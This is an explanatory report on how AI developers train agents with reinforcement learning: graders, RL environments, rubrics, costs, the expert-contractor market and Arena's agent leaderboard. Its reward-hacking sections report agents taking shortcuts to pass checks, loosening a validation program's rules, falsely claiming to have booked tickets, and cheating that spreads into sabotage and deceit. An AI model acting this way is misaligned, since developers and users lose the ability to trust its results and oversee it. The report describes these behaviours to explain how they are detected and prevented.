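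Real training runs can be much larger. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that each training step for Nemotron 3.5 Super, a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, used a batch of 8,192 attempts, 16 per task. If people had spent ten minutes reviewing each attempt, the 120 steps of the model's main reinforcement learning stage would have required about 164,000 hours of review. NVIDIA then trained a specialist version on agent tasks and allowed up to two hours per attempt, so ten minutes may be far too little time to check one of those.

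Chat training had the same problem, and RLHF solved it with a reward model. For agents, even collecting the comparisons to train a reward model would take a lot of human time. InstructGPT's contractors covered 33,000 prompts. Comparing just one pair of agent attempts at each of 33,000 tasks would take 11,000 hours, at ten minutes per attempt.

A reward model would also be harder to trust. It usually judges text, while the evidence of success may be in a file or a database. An agent can write that it has updated a customer's record without having done so, much as Williams and colleagues' model learned to falsely tell users it had booked their tickets. Scale AI, which sells simulated workplaces for training agents, says its experts write checks for real changes in the system, "not just whether an agent produced plausible text".

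An agent on a long task can also end up in many more situations unlike the reward model's training examples, where the reward model's scores are least reliable.

### From math problems to agents

Developers could avoid the problem in mathematics and programming, because software can check the result and supply a verifiable reward. The same result always gets the same score, the check costs almost nothing to run, and developers can see exactly what they are rewarding.

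In an article that Epoch AI published in early 2026, Barber and Denain trace the current wave of training to OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in 2024 that learned from math and coding problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, followed in 2025, and its training used rules to check its answers. Later OpenAI models could also use tools while they reasoned. Zhang, Geng and colleagues describe how researchers then turned from fixed sets of preferences to training on whole tasks.

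Further training could produce large gains without a new base model. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI used the same base model for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. It attributes 18 months of improvement to the training OpenAI did after building that base model.

Like a vote, a pass-or-fail test yields at most one bit of information about an attempt and doesn't show which step failed. But software can run the test on every attempt, and an algorithm can learn a lot by comparing dozens of attempts at the same task.

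GRPO, the algorithm that Gunjal and colleagues used with rubrics, makes that comparison by calculating an advantage for each attempt. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives the formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a task 64 times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 2/64, or about 0.03, and the standard deviation is about 0.17. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of about +5.6 and each failure about −0.18. Training then makes the steps in the two successful attempts considerably more likely and the steps in the other 62 slightly less likely. If half the attempts had succeeded, each success would have received only +1, because dividing by the standard deviation gives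 rare successes much more weight.

GLM-5's developers left out that division when they trained the model on agent tasks. Without it, each success in the same example would get +0.97 and each failure −0.03. A rare success would still count about twice as much as a success on a task the model solves half the time, instead of 5.6 times as much.

Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, even a pointless detour in a successful attempt. Over many attempts, helpful steps should appear more often among the successes, so their advantages add up, while the advantages of detours tend to cancel out.

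If all 64 attempts pass, or all 64 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. A useful task must therefore be hard enough that the model fails sometimes, but not always.

### Building one office task

A developer needs thousands of such tasks, and coding supplies many of them nearly ready-made. Kourabi and Patel describe a project called SWE-rebench that filtered about 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub down to 21,336 tasks. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the programmer's fix, all the failing tests passed after it, and the fix broke nothing that had worked. A language model wrote the installation instructions, so the process needed little new human work.

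Office work rarely comes with tests, so someone who knows the job has to decide what a correct result looks like and how software can check for it. According to Kourabi and Patel, professionals hired for this work design tasks, write the expected solutions, specify the rewards and sometimes grade the models' attempts. Much of the expert's work therefore comes before training, and a single well-made check can then score many thousands of attempts.

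For their article, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at leading AI labs, newer labs and startups that build training tasks. In one of their examples, an agent turns raw sales data in a spreadsheet into a pivot table, which groups and totals the rows of a larger table. The details below are invented to show how the practices the interviewees described would apply to this task.

An RL environment is a simulated workplace in which an agent attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. In one example, engineers build a working copy of a spreadsheet program, and a sales analyst supplies 12,000 orders with the kinds of problems found in real records. Some orders appear twice, returned goods have negative amounts, and the Northeast region sometimes appears as "NE". Tidy, generated data would make the task much easier. The software must also work properly. One lab researcher complained to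 Barber and Denain about the many buggy copies of websites on offer, which are useless for training.

The analyst writes the prompt as a manager might: "Build a pivot table of net revenue by region for the third quarter." The word "net" means the agent should subtract returns. Without it, two competent analysts could reach different totals, and the grader would mark one of them wrong. Missing information was also the clearest source of disagreement among the physicians in HealthBench.

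**The hidden check.** The analyst does the task and saves the result as a reference. An engineer then writes a grader that the agent cannot see. A simple grader would compare the totals, but the analyst knows other ways in which the table could be wrong:

| What the grader checks | Mistake or shortcut it catches |
|---|---|
| Each region's total is within $1 of the analyst's | Counting duplicates or ignoring returns |
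| The table has exactly five regions | Treating "NE" and "Northeast" as different places |
| A total changes when the grader edits a sale and refreshes the table | Pasting in plain numbers instead of building a pivot table |
| The original orders are still there | Deleting rows that caused trouble |

In a trial solve, a second analyst does the task without seeing the solution. If the analyst's total differs from the reference, the prompt may be ambiguous or the reference may be wrong. A trial solve is especially important when a model fails every time, because the task could be very hard or impossible. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that a pass rate of zero is a problem unless another person has solved the task blind.

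To calibrate a task's difficulty, the developer runs the current model on it many times. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2 percent pass rate, the chance of at least one success is about 73 percent in 64 attempts but only 28 percent in 16. If the task is too hard, the analyst can remove a complication, such as the duplicate orders. If it is too easy, the analyst can add one that occurs in real work, such as sales in a second currency.

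The right difficulty also changes as the model improves. One interviewee suggested a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 percent, because the model may begin to solve the hardest ones later in training. A developer might drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70 percent.

Finally, an analyst audits the attempts that passed, reading them to check whether they should have. The analyst may find that an agent took last quarter's totals from an old report an engineer had left in a folder. The team then removes the file or changes the grader and runs the model again. A founder told Barber and Denain that making a grader robust takes "many many iterations".

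The interviewees considered experts easier to find than to manage. One worried about contractors who let language models do the work, which could put the models' mistakes in a task's answer key. A founder said that knowledge of the field and prompting skill matter more than machine-learning skill when writing tasks. Founders who sell such tasks have an interest in presenting them as hard to make, but the checks in the pivot-table example do depend on knowing the mistakes analysts make, and an engineer could easily miss some of those checks.

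### When the model beats the grader

The main weakness of verifiable rewards is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score from the grader without doing the intended work. The problem is older than chatbots. OpenAI used a boat game as an example in its 2016 post *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, which warned that a badly specified reward could lead an agent to collect reward signals at the expense of other measures of success.

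GRPO can reinforce a shortcut as strongly as a real solution. Suppose two of 64 attempts at the spreadsheet task pass. In one, the agent builds the pivot table. In the other, it calculates the totals separately and pastes them in. If the grader checks only the totals, both attempts get an advantage of +5.6. If pasting is easier, it may soon account for most of the successes, and the rising pass rate will look like progress even though most passing attempts don't build the pivot table.

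Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task, even though models had become better behaved over the previous year. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked".

Reward hacking remains common in recent tests when a task is hard or a shortcut is available. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that, on hard problems, nearly every coding model tested tried to obtain the answer instead of deriving it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measured what agents do when researchers plant optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Judges classified the final solution as reward hacking in 57.1 percent of their decisions. The rate was 82.5 percent on a task whose training and test data overlapped, and 16.3 percent on one whose data contained no real pattern.

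The 57.1 percent figure shows that many agents will use a shortcut they come across. It is not an estimate of how often they cheat in ordinary work, because the researchers planted the shortcuts. Telling agents to produce valid results lowered the cheating rate by only about 6 percentage points on average, and it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate by 8.3 points.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging, but a test can count only the kinds of cheating its designers know how to detect.

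Reward hacking can also affect what a model does outside the task. Anthropic researchers found that it could develop into sabotage and deceit, according to Bordoloi's *The Cheating Machine* (2025). In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave models a harmless preference for certain cheeses and then trained them with rewards for hacking. A model that had learned the preference as an assigned rule still chose the preferred cheese on 359 of 360 questions. For a model that had learned it in another way, the rate dropped to 46.4 percent. The effect on unrelated behavior therefore depends on the model's earlier training.

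Developers face the same problem when agents help prepare training data. The K2-Horizon team used coding agents to convert public datasets into a common format and ran every example through a program that rejected faulty ones. When the program rejected most of a dataset, the easiest way for an agent to get more examples accepted was to loosen the rules. The team put a notice at the top of the program telling agents not to change the rules unless the user typed a secret word.

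*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards from a grader. This is plausible when the errors are random. If a grader wrongly fails one correct spreadsheet in ten, correct work still receives a much higher average reward than incorrect work. But a model that finds a loophole is rewarded every time it uses it, as happened with the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. A developer therefore needs to know what kind of mistakes a grader makes as well as how many.

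Outsiders can rarely check the reward used to train an agent. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, notes that developers who release such an agent typically don't include a version of its reward that others can run. The survey also separates two requirements for a reward, that it reflect what the agent really did and that it rest on current evidence. For example, a grader with an accurate record of the agent's actions will still reward an outdated fact if it checks the agent's answer against an old copy of the web.

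### What tests miss

Even a grader that no model can cheat may reward mediocre work. A researcher at one of the newer labs told Barber and Denain that many programs can pass the same tests, but some are better designed. An agent could pass every check in the pivot-table task and still leave the columns unlabeled and the layout cluttered. It might also send the manager a cheerful message that omits a one-third drop in the Northeast's sales. Training on the tests alone doesn't reward the agent for doing better.

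One response is to have programs check more of the work. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, recommends this wherever possible, but its author accepts that programs mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness. A program can confirm that the message contains the word "Northeast", but deciding whether the message gives the drop enough prominence takes judgment.

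Experts can put much of that judgment into a rubric. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes training GLM 4.6, an open model, with expert-written rubrics in a simulated customer-support workplace. After one pass through the training tasks, the model did 11.4 percentage points better on new tasks from the same workplace. It also improved on tests from elsewhere:

| Test | Improvement |
|---|---|
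| New tasks in the same simulated workplace | 11.4 points |
| Retail customer service | 7.4 points |
| Long tasks with many tools | 6.8 points |
| Calling several software functions at once | 4.5 points |

The last three results are the most useful because a model that had only learned to score well with one workplace's grader would probably not have improved on them. The long tasks included managing groups of servers and grading coursework, which have little in common with customer support. The model also became more reliable, solving 17.6 percent of tasks in all three runs, up from 9.3 percent before training. These figures only compare the model before and after training, so they do not show how much of the gain came from having experts write the rubrics.

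Rubrics bring back the weaknesses of AI judges, and a judge's mistakes can harm training more than its overall accuracy suggests. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training agents for many kinds of work, warns that ordinary accuracy is not enough for choosing a reward model. In the earlier example of 64 attempts with two successes, a judge that fails every attempt is right 97 percent of the time but gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Another judge that passes both successes and two failures is equally accurate, but half of its rewards go to failed attempts.

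Improving a model's tone may need experts to write examples rather than give scores or rules, because people can recognize good tone more easily than they can define it. GLM-5's developers found that training only on model-written answers tends to produce verbose, formulaic prose, so they added answers written by skilled people as examples of style and quality.

### How developers combine rewards now

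Technical reports from 2026 describe mixtures of these methods. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds signs of rubric-like criteria in the training or data preparation of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though the developers often document these methods only partly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), another survey, describes an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for problems with fixed answers with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either kind of reward alone.

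A developer can add several rewards together for the same attempt. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, uses this formula:

reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

Suppose one report scores 0.8 on the rubric, 0.5 on format, 0.5 on citations and 0 on its use of search, for a total of 0.6. A second report scores 0.6 on the rubric and 0.5 on citations but gets full marks for format and search, for a total of 0.7. Training favors the second report even though the first has better content.

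Models can also learn to pursue rewards for good habits even when those habits don't help with the task. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 can divide a job among several helper agents. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot rewarded the model for the final result, for saving time by running helpers in parallel, and for making sure the helpers finished. It gradually reduced the last two rewards to zero during training. Otherwise, the model could have earned extra reward by creating helpers it did not need.

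Another approach is to send each task to the grader that suits it. AgentOmnia's system assigns an attempt to fixed rules, a rubric or both. If a rule-based check fails to run, an AI judge scores the attempt instead. GLM-5's developers combined three kinds of reward in the part of training that covers general conversation and writing, because each has a different weakness:

| Kind of reward | Main strength | Main weakness |
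|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Precise and easy to interpret | Cover only what a rule can express |
| Reward model that gives a single score | Consistent and efficient | Easier for the model to exploit |
| Language model that evaluates the answer | Harder to exploit | Scores vary more |

For agent tasks, they relied on outcomes that software could verify. They built more than 10,000 training environments for software engineering and terminal work, and a method for generating difficult search questions.

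Developers disagree about how much human preference data they still need. DeepSeek dropped the traditional reward model from its V4 training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules and tests for work that is easy to verify. For everything else, the company uses rubrics and has the model judge its own answers, while also training it to judge better. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. This saves a great deal of labeling, but Chen and colleagues found that strong models tend to favor their own answers when those answers are wrong. The human annotations may therefore matter more than one would expect from such a small set.

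NVIDIA still trains on preferences but has changed the stage at which it uses them. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (April 2026), the company trained first on verifiable rewards in many environments and last with RLHF. It trained on long software tasks separately because those attempts are slow. Two months later, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) described a single stage of verifiable rewards that covered office work, coding, search, safety and chat. NVIDIA then transferred the skills of more than ten specialist models to the main one. By October, it was training Nemotron 3.5 Super with verifiable rewards and RLHF in the same stage, sending each attempt to the appropriate test or reward model.

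NVIDIA also trained a conversation specialist for Nemotron 3.5, mainly through RLHF with newly collected preference data. A reward model compared each of the specialist's answers with one from another company's open model and averaged its scores across several criteria, so even this preference training used rubrics. When NVIDIA combined its specialists, the agent specialist supplied 35 percent of the prompts in the first round and the conversation specialist supplied 20 percent. In the second round, NVIDIA dropped the agent specialist and raised the conversation specialist's share to 30 percent. It wanted to improve the model's chat quality, for example on LMArena-style evaluations.

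## What do AI companies now pay people to do?

AI companies still pay people to judge chatbot answers, but since 2025 much of their new hiring and spending has gone to specialists who write tasks, worked solutions and grading criteria for agents.

### From general tutors to specialists

On September 12, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off at least 500 of the workers who labeled data for its chatbot, Grok. They were "generalist" tutors, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). The next day xAI announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine, finance and science. It advertised pay of $45 to $100 an hour for tutors, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025).

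*OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) describes a secret OpenAI project, Mercury, in which more than 100 former investment bankers wrote prompts and built financial models for $150 an hour.

By January 2026 OpenAI was also asking contractors, through the data company Handshake AI, to upload real work from current or past jobs, according to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* (2026). Contractors had to include the original request, and OpenAI gave them a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to remove private data (Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*). A real request paired with the finished work shows how managers ask for things and what they accept, which is hard to invent. The work may also contain a former employer's secrets, which the contractor has to notice.

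In February 2026, Chetan Rane, who runs Scale AI's products for agents and reinforcement learning (RL) environments, said that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from "probably less than a quarter" six months earlier (Kantrowitz 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Some of that increase may reflect a change in Scale's customers. Kourabi and Patel report that several labs mostly stopped buying from Scale after Meta absorbed much of the company, because they didn't want Meta to see what data they needed.

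xAI's own expansion stalled. In June 2026 it paused the hiring of specialists, after spending the first months of the year recruiting accountants, scientists and even comedians (Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026)). Bhowmik (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*, called the pause temporary and linked it to staffing problems and a reorganization. Days later the team still included hundreds of experts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026), so the pause is weak evidence that xAI no longer needed them.

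Mercor's accounts give a better idea of total demand. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and 91 percent of it came from companies that build AI models. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarized in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. In June, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year, about double the January rate.

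Mercor's chief executive, Foody, announced in November 2026 that investors had valued the company at $20 billion (*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Osawa reported later that month that Mercor planned to open an office in Asia and win Chinese model developers as customers (*Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

### What a task costs

Most training tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, according to the people Barber and Denain interviewed for their article on RL environments. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare.

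The simulated workplace costs extra. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack, the office messaging program. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 copy used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Developers can also reuse the copy for later models. An exclusive deal that keeps it from competitors costs four to five times as much.

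Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of the simple website copies for ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, 300 of them would cost $6 million, about 0.03% of the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies, probably to drive prices down.

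A cheap task can be a false economy because a developer also pays to train on it. Mechanize, a startup that sells software-engineering tasks, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task. The example below compares two batches of tasks, with invented shares of usable ones:

| | Cheap tasks | Carefully made tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Price per task | $200 | $2,000 |
| Computing per task | $2,400 | $2,400 |
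| Share that work properly | 50% | 95% |
| Total cost per working task | $5,200 | About $4,630 |

The careful tasks cost ten times as much to buy but less to use. If more than about 56 percent of the cheap tasks worked, though, the cheap batch would be the better value on this measure. Developers can also discard some faulty tasks after a small trial, before they spend the full $2,400. Mechanize's estimate alone therefore doesn't establish that expensive tasks are a bargain. The stronger reason to pay for quality is that a model trained with a faulty grader can learn a shortcut, and the developer then has to find and undo the damage.

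### What a vote costs

Arena lets its voters use the models for free instead of paying them, and charges labs by the number of contests they want, according to Sacra. Mercor charges labs $60 to $200 an hour for people such as doctors, lawyers and PhDs to grade answers.

The difference in price explains how Arena can collect so many judgments. An expert's first review in GDPval cost an estimated $86. At that price, the 9.2 million votes behind Arena's text leaderboard in November would have cost about $790 million. This comparison overstates the advantage of votes, since the reviews took 109 minutes on average and a vote may take seconds. Someone also has to pay for the computing that produces the two answers in each vote.

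Labs evidently still want what Arena sells. Its annualized revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026, and its valuation rose from $1.7 billion in January to $3.1 billion in October. But Constantin (2026) notes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's chief executive acknowledged the income depends on usage and is not recurring. It will fall if labs run fewer evaluations. Some of the $100 million also comes from ordinary businesses choosing a model, rather than from labs.

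In June, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year, 20 times Arena's. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so it would keep roughly $670 million, still more than six times Arena's total. By this measure, labs spend far more on expert work than on public votes, but they would do so even if they valued both equally, because experts need wages.

### Who profits from which claim

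Every large supplier of human feedback has a theory of good feedback that favors its own product:

| Company | What it sells | Claim that helps its sales | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | Work by experts and other skilled people | Casual voters reward style over truth | Close to $1 billion (estimate, January 2026) |
| Mercor | Work by professionals | Better models need more specialized knowledge | $2 billion (annualized, June 2026) |
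| Scale | Human feedback and RL environments | Agents need tasks built for each kind of work | More than $1.4 billion (2024) |
| Prolific | Access to verified participants | Ordinary people mostly reward substance | About $350 million (annualized, April 2026) |
| Arena | Evaluations by its visitors | Real users are the right judges | $100 million (annualized, June 2026) |

Arena has the most direct conflict of interest, because it ranks companies that pay it. Arena responds that the industry needs a neutral third party. In its October funding announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), it argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested, and that Arena had begun to serve as that third party. It can also cite in its defense its factuality ranking, which lowered the scores of many of the models its voters liked best.

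Arena has a good reason to be fair, because a ranking that labs could buy would soon be worthless to them. But its income may influence its rules. Labs pay by the number of contests, so the limit on private versions that *The Leaderboard Illusion* called for could cost Arena money. Arena also has its own product to promote. In October it released a new version of Max, which chooses a model for each agent task, and advertised it with results from its own agent evaluations.

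Foody, by contrast, presents it as a strength that Mercor serves both AI labs and the businesses that use their models. Mercor uses the same experts and evaluation methods for both, and Foody argues that each kind of work improves the other. That may be true, but a business that asks Mercor which agent to use is getting advice from a company that also works for the agents' makers. One of Mercor's investors, NVIDIA, also develops models. Mercor's APEX benchmarks do score work against criteria set in advance, which leaves less room for favoritism than judging by general impression would.

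Scale's best defense is that its researchers have published results that could hurt its sales, including the experiment in which AI-written rubrics did about as well as physicians' rubrics. Rane told Kantrowitz that there are "fundamental limitations" on how well this kind of training carries over to new situations. That claim fits the company's interests more closely, because if that is true, developers need to buy tasks for each kind of work. But expert-written rubrics improved GLM 4.6 on tests outside its simulated workplace, which suggests that some skills do carry over.

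Readers can check the examples in Surge's attack on Arena, such as the cake-pan vote, without trusting the company, but they can't do the same for its 52 percent disagreement rate. Prolific defends HUMAINE by pointing out that it recruited a sample of the general population instead of relying on whoever visits a website, but outsiders can't check the conversations.

The businesses behind crowdsourced and expert feedback also overlap. Experts now make up 30 percent of Prolific's participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Felicis and Salesforce have invested in both Mercor and Arena, so they can profit whichever kind of feedback labs prefer.

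### Pay and conditions

In October 2026 recruiters advertised unusually high hourly rates of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists, and up to $120 for software engineers. On December 4, the job board behind AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* had 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. In law, medicine and finance, the typical advertised rate for roles open to US residents ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge. For a typical kind of AI training work, the highest-paying platform offered more than four times as much as the lowest-paying one.

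An hourly rate is a poor guide to income if the work can stop at any time. A Chinese news feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a writer identified as Katya, who had lost content-marketing work to AI. She clicked on an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more and reached a Mercor page that asked her to do an interview with an AI called Melvin. She found this suspicious and closed the page. A few weeks later, still out of work, she was invited to apply to Mercor and did the interview. To take the job, she had to pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

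Katya joined several hundred people who wrote example questions for a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours. Nobody told her which company's model she was training. The project paused after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money to rent an apartment.

Mercor sent her next offer on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory meeting. This time she had to rate a chatbot's conversations with users, many of whom seemed to be practicing English, on criteria such as tone and whether the chatbot followed instructions. Companies evidently still pay people to judge ordinary chat.

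Foody says that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, but the company has said that about 30,000 work through it each week, or fewer than one in a hundred. Two-thirds of its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $410 million, which is roughly $525 a week for each of 30,000 people over 26 weeks. This average is rough because the revenue and headcount figures may cover different periods, but it suggests that most contractors work part-time or earn far less than the headline rates.

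Some contractors earn far more than others. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who made about as much in an hour as another contractor made in a week. The workforce also includes people with few alternatives, such as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other jobs, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

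*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the labor union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers US data workers more broadly. Its complaints include low wages, unpaid training, time spent waiting for work and sudden loss of access to it. The union has an interest in drawing attention to bad conditions, but Katya describes a similar loss of work in a job that paid well.

Bad working conditions can also make the data less accurate. Katya was so worried about losing the second project that she worked until she could no longer stay awake, and tired reviewers are more likely to miss mistakes.

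### Can AI write the tasks?

AI already writes many of the software engineering tasks used to train models. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, a system in which a language model installs a working program and then plants bugs in it. The system keeps a bug only if the bug makes at least one of the program's existing tests fail, so those tests can serve as the grader. DeepSeek extracted 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Buying that many at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost about $5 million to $49 million.

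Other professions have fewer ready-made tests. According to Kourabi and Patel, people still wrote most rubrics in January 2026 and labs concentrated on buying data from people, though a few companies were trying to have models write the rubrics. Scale's experiment with medical rubrics suggests that models can do this if an expert first supplies a good answer, so each task would need less of the expert's time. DeepSeek has gone further with V4, which judges many of its own answers.

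These savings had not reduced Mercor's sales by mid-2026. When each task takes less expert time, a lab may order more tasks. Labs can also work with experts directly instead of through a supplier, as OpenAI is trying to do by building its own human data team.

Mercor's forecasts imply that contractors will get a smaller share of its revenue. The company expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its services, to rise from 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 46 percent in 2027 and 56 percent in 2030. Direct costs, such as contractors' pay, would then fall from $67 of every $100 in sales to $54 and then $44. Contractors could still earn more in total if sales grow fast enough. Mercor shared these forecasts while it was raising money, so they may be optimistic.

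Some researchers think RL environments could replace human feedback for some purposes. Mercor has prepared for that by buying Deeptune, a startup that spent two years building copies of hundreds of business applications for agents to practice in. Foody still expects to need people who know how a job is done and how a particular company wants it done, since a copy of an accounting program doesn't show which invoices that company's accountants would question.

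## What can ordinary users still tell developers about agents?

A person who gives an agent real work knows things that the designer of an RL environment has to guess. A shop owner who asks for a stock-tracking page knows which products customers return, what confused the staff about the old page, and what has to work by Monday. The owner may also discover the agent's mistakes by using the page. Test authors also can't think of every job. In some of the heaviest sessions on Arena's agent service, people built a TV schedule for live sports and an autopilot for an underwater vehicle.

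### From votes to whole sessions

Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard for agents, on June 4, 2026. Nobody votes between two answers on it. A visitor works with one agent, sometimes over hundreds of turns, and never learns which model runs it. Arena then looks for signs of success or failure in the record of the session. It began with five signals:

| Original signal | How Arena scored it | Source of the evidence |
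|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task | User |
| Praise or complaint | Whether explicit praise outnumbered explicit complaints | User |
| Response to corrections | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix | User |
| Recovery from command errors | How many more commands the agent needed before one worked | Software |
| Invented tools | Whether the agent called a tool that does not exist | Software |

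The first three depend on the user's competence. Someone who can't read code may approve a program with a serious security flaw, thank the agent and never ask for a correction. The last two come from the software, which records an error whether or not the user notices. But they cover only a small part of the job, because a command can run without an error and still delete the wrong column of a spreadsheet.

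### Why Arena assigns models at random

If visitors chose their own models, experienced programmers might take their hardest problems to the most expensive one. It could then fail more often than a cheap model that mostly handled simple requests. Arena avoids this by picking a model at random for each session, as researchers assign treatments in a medical trial. Over many sessions, every model gets about the same mixture of people and tasks. Arena calls its method causal tracing. In words, the basic calculation is:

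effect of a model = average result in its own sessions − average result across all models, counting each model equally

Here is an example with invented figures:

| Model | Sessions | Confirmed successes | Success rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 480 | 80% | +10 points |
| B | 300 | 210 | 70% | 0 |
| C | 100 | 60 | 60% | −10 points |

The three success rates average 70 percent, so A's effect is +10 points. Pooling all 1,000 sessions would give a 75 percent success rate and cut A's effect to +5 points, only because A handled most of the sessions.

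Arena repeats this for each signal and averages the effects, giving recent sessions more weight. In Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored +20.35 percent at its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra scored +15.15 percent, and GPT-6 Luna scored −4.80 percent at its lowest setting. A model's score can fall without any change in its behavior when a strong new model raises the average.

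The assignment isn't perfectly random in practice. According to Arena's help page, the system may switch to another model mid-session if a response is likely to fail. If Arena leaves those sessions out, it misses some of an unreliable model's failures. If it keeps them, it may credit the model with another model's work.

### Rewriting the signals

Two of the original signals gave no credit to agents that avoided mistakes. The score for responding to corrections counted only what happened after a user stepped in. An agent that needed 2 corrections in 100 turns and fixed 1 mistake would score 50 percent, while one that needed 40 corrections and fixed 32 mistakes would score 80 percent, although the first needed far less supervision. On September 30, according to its changelog, Arena began scoring every reply it could judge, with a heavier penalty for repeated corrections.

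The score for recovering from command errors likewise excluded sessions without errors, and its simple rules sometimes counted an empty search as a failure. On October 12, Arena began counting failures per command and using an AI judge to decide whether the agent had caused each one. The score still starts from the software's record, but it now also depends on the judge.

On November 18 Arena updated its methodology again, introducing an Agent Arena Index that gives equal weight to four signals: task completion (the new name for confirmed success), praise versus complaint, steerability (how the agent responds to corrections) and bash reliability (how well it succeeds with typed commands). Invented tools no longer count toward the score. Users' reactions now make up three-quarters of it, up from three-fifths in June, so the ranking depends more on how well Arena's visitors can judge the work.

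Arena also ranks agents by kind of work. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for November 22 covered 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions. These are four of the leading models:

| Model and setting | Index | Task completion score | Median cost per task | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 | 26 minutes |
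| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 | Not available |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | 1,293 | $2.17 | 17 minutes |

Sonnet scored about the same as Fable on task completion at a quarter of the cost, so Fable's large overall lead must come from the other signals. The measured costs are also useful because list prices don't show how much work a model will do. Arena found that some models with lower list prices cost more in practice because they took more steps or their users needed more turns to get what they wanted.

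### When a satisfied user is wrong

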